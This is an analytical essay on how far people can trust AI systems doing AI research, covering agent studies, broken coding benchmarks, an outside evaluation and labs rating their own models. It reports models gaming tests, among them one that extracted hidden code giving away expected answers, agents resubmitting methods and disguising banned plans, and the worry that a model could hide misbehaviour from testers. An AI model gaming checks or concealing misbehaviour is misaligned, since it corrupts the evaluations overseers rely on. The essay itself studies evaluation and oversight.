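In an early trial closer to the handover, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only the same ten faults. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether such improvements survive further training on other tasks, and they say their results may not apply to research that is harder to check. Two of the three have ties to Anthropic, which makes the models.

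### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two papers. Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet published them, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models can take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it learned from. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

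They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults on rented machines. Their initial ideas also resembled the authors' own. But they tried those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, gave up quickly and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents spent less than half their money. When the researchers repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its money in just over two days and produced a paper with much the same faults.

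Two papers are a very small sample, and only the first is close to AI safety. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and helped write the study. Some of the study's leading researchers are known for arguing that AI won't soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Scores this low are still unlikely to be bad luck, especially since the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections.

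The two studies are compatible. Chen's agents could fail 149 times and succeed once, because the score identified the success. Kirgis's agents had to recognise for themselves when an idea was worth pursuing. AI systems therefore seem easiest to use where people least need to defer to them. If a score measures methods well, people can use it to choose the best one without trusting the judgement of the agent that proposed it.

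Open-ended research needs expert reviewers, who are better at judging an AI less capable than they are than a more capable one. They might reject a correct paper as obscure because it was beyond them, or accept a wrong one because they couldn't see the error. Replacing them with AI reviewers doesn't obviously help. Kirgis and colleagues note that their AI reviewers may have recognised bad work or may simply have rejected everything. With only two papers, both bad, there is no way to tell which.

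### Broken benchmarks

A flawed test gives unreliable scores. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programming, asks models to fix 500 real faults in public software and checks each repair with hidden tests. Three experts had examined every problem before it went into the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some of the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked.

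Models had also seen some of the answers in training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of particular problems or their official fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve as written.

About 82 of the 138 problems were flawed, and these made up 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Any large further gain would have suggested that models remembered answers, but people reading the rankings would have taken it for progress.

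OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken. The top pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rate means about 587 passes, but only 482 tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. OpenAI doesn't make this calculation. Lenient tests may explain some of those passes, since one common flaw was a test that accepted incomplete repairs.

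The second audit was mildly encouraging because it showed that AI systems can help people find faults in the tests used to judge those systems. AI agents helped with the audit and, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks. This was fewer than the engineers found, but many were of the same kinds.

### One model, three scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, by exploiting bugs in the test or breaking the rules. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

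| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The figures are so far apart partly because the time horizon comes from fitting a curve to successes and failures. Suppose that a model's chance of completing a task of length t is

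1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.6)

where h is the time horizon and 0.6 is a made-up value for how quickly success falls off with length. If the model completes 45% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is about 11 hours. If cheating raises that to 85%, the horizon jumps to about 290 hours. Few tasks in the test are long enough to show whether the model could really work for that long.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how often the model will do the job properly. But this may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. The choice also affects the model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be a huge advance.

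METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's own results.

### Laboratories that rate their own models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. That is probably right, but the people who have that evidence also have an interest in what it shows. In September 2026 Anthropic published such a measure, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

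This is circular if the figure is meant as a reason to trust Claude with research, because anyone who accepts it already has to trust Claude's judgement of research. It isn't worthless, though. Suppose Claude really leads a share π of the work, and the rating model gives it credit for a share s of that work and, wrongly, for a share f of the rest. The published figure will be

πs + (1 − π)f

Since the February figure was below 1%, f must have been about 1% or less that month. If it stayed that low, false credit explains very little of the rise to 26%. But f could have increased if a different model did the later ratings, or if Claude's reports of its work began to sound more authoritative. With s at 90% and f at 19%, a true share of 10% would be measured as 26%. Outsiders could settle much of this by having the same model rate the work from both months, and by rating a random sample themselves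 without knowing which month each piece came from.

Chen's study has a smaller version of the problem, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. Chen and colleagues report cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in some it had tried to disguise a banned plan. If the checks missed half the cheating, the true rate was nearly 5%. A model may be especially likely to overlook tricks that it would use itself, so people would need to read some of the attempts that passed.

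Outside evaluators could supply such checks, but only with enough access and independence. OpenAI let METR see the model's raw chain of thought and told METR about incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says these conditions didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

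Outside testers may need more than access to the finished model. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training could have made it better at avoiding detection. Testers who couldn't examine how the company had trained and monitored the model would then be unable to tell whether a clean result meant that it behaved well or that it hid its misbehaviour.

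### Which experts on AI risk?

Experts on AI risk disagree widely, which makes it hard for someone who can't judge any of this to defer to them. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the academics behind Kirgis's study think runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These estimates predate today's systems.

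Each group has some claim to be the one to trust. Laboratory leaders see new models first, but they raise money by persuading investors that the models are powerful. Academics have less financial interest in the models, but also less access to them. Machine-learning researchers know how to build the systems, but that doesn't mean they know how the systems will affect the world. Superforecasters have good records, though mostly on questions about the next year or so. A layperson can't easily identify the best judge, and different people have reason to follow different ones, so neither of Viehoff's conditions, identifiability and convergence, seems to hold.

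Surveying the experts in one field is a poor way to settle the dispute, because people's opinions influence which field they join. Suppose 200 of 1,000 computer scientists think AI is very dangerous. If 10% of those 200 go into AI safety, and 1% of the other 800 do, the field will have 20 worried members and 8 unworried ones. A survey would find 71% of the field worried, compared with 20% of the original 1,000, even though joining the field taught its members nothing. Similar sorting could make the staff of an AI company look too relaxed.

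Redwood Research doesn't regard the disagreement as a serious objection to deferring to AI systems. Its essay names four well-known figures who disagree with each other a great deal, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Nate Soares, who has argued that developers should stop building superhuman AI. It says AI systems with judgement as good as any of the four would probably be good enough. Mistakes on the hardest questions might make the work five times slower, and human researchers would face the same difficulty.

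The comparison with human researchers is fair, but "five times slower" is a strange measure of the harm if the dispute is about whether to do the work at all. If Soares is right, a team that shares Kaplan's judgement may build something it should never have built. The essay suggests combining systems with different outlooks, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one. People can at least see that human experts disagree. If a company trained all its AI advisers towards one outlook, their agreement would hide the dispute without settling it.

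### From questions people can check to questions they can't

People might test an AI adviser on questions with known answers and, if it does well, trust it on contested ones. Redwood Research suggests forecasting as one test. Developers would avoid training a system directly on forecasts, give it plenty of resources, and ask it to predict events as well as it could. Forecasting well would require judgement and real effort, as safety research does. Another test is whether a system can reproduce research that an institute finished but never published. Bowkis and colleagues propose tests on questions that specialists can answer but non-specialists can't. The non-specialists would supervise the AI, and the specialists would then check how often it had misled the non-specialists.

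All these tests can build up a record, as AI forecasters are already doing, but a record on one kind of question doesn't show how well an adviser does on another. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on questions that people can check. If its skill carries over, it will also be right 90% of the time on contested ones, and if not, it will be right a fraction w of the time. It will do better than human experts who are right 70% of the time only if the probability that its skill carries over is above

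(0.7 − w) / (0.9 − w)

Suppose an AI answers 90% of checkable questions correctly and needs to be right 70% of the time on questions that can't be checked. The probability that its skill carries over must then be at least 50% if the AI would otherwise be guessing between two answers, and at least 75% if it would otherwise be right only 10% of the time. An AI could be right that rarely if its training had rewarded it for agreeing with people on questions they usually get wrong. Ten thousand more correct answers on checkable questions would make the 90% figure more certain, but they might hardly change the probability that the skill carries over.

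The studies by Chen and Kirgis give a reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.8 did very well when it could see a score and badly when it had to decide what good research looked like. The tasks and setups also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but anyone who had relied on the first result to predict the second would have been wrong. Experts' intuitions were not much better. Before Kirgis's study, 12 of the people who later co-wrote it made predictions, and 9 of the 11 who answered one question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

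Developers could test how far a skill carries over by training a system only on work that people can check in an hour, then seeing how it performs on work that takes a week to check, and then a month. Redwood Research would like to plot such results and extend the line to work that nobody can check. If performance falls at each step, developers have a strong reason not to defer to the system. If it holds steady, they have a weaker reason to defer, because extending the line to uncheckable work is still a guess. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on a checkable substitute is likewise only as useful as the substitute is faithful to the real task.

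There may be too little time to test an AI's answers or check its research. A question about next year takes a year to resolve, however fast the AI answers it. Checking research is slow too. At 50 times human speed, an AI does 50 months of one person's work in a month. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, one reviewer needs five months to catch up. Ten reviewers could finish in two weeks if they could divide the work, but that is difficult when the research is one long argument.

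The essay proposes handing work over gradually. Developers could run a trial lasting a fifth as long as the planned handover, on projects that wouldn't be dangerous if they went wrong. People could also keep making the strategic decisions for a while and leave AI systems the work that is easier to check. This would slow the work somewhat, and a laboratory might decide the delay was too risky if it thought its rivals were close behind, which it would probably judge by their benchmark scores.
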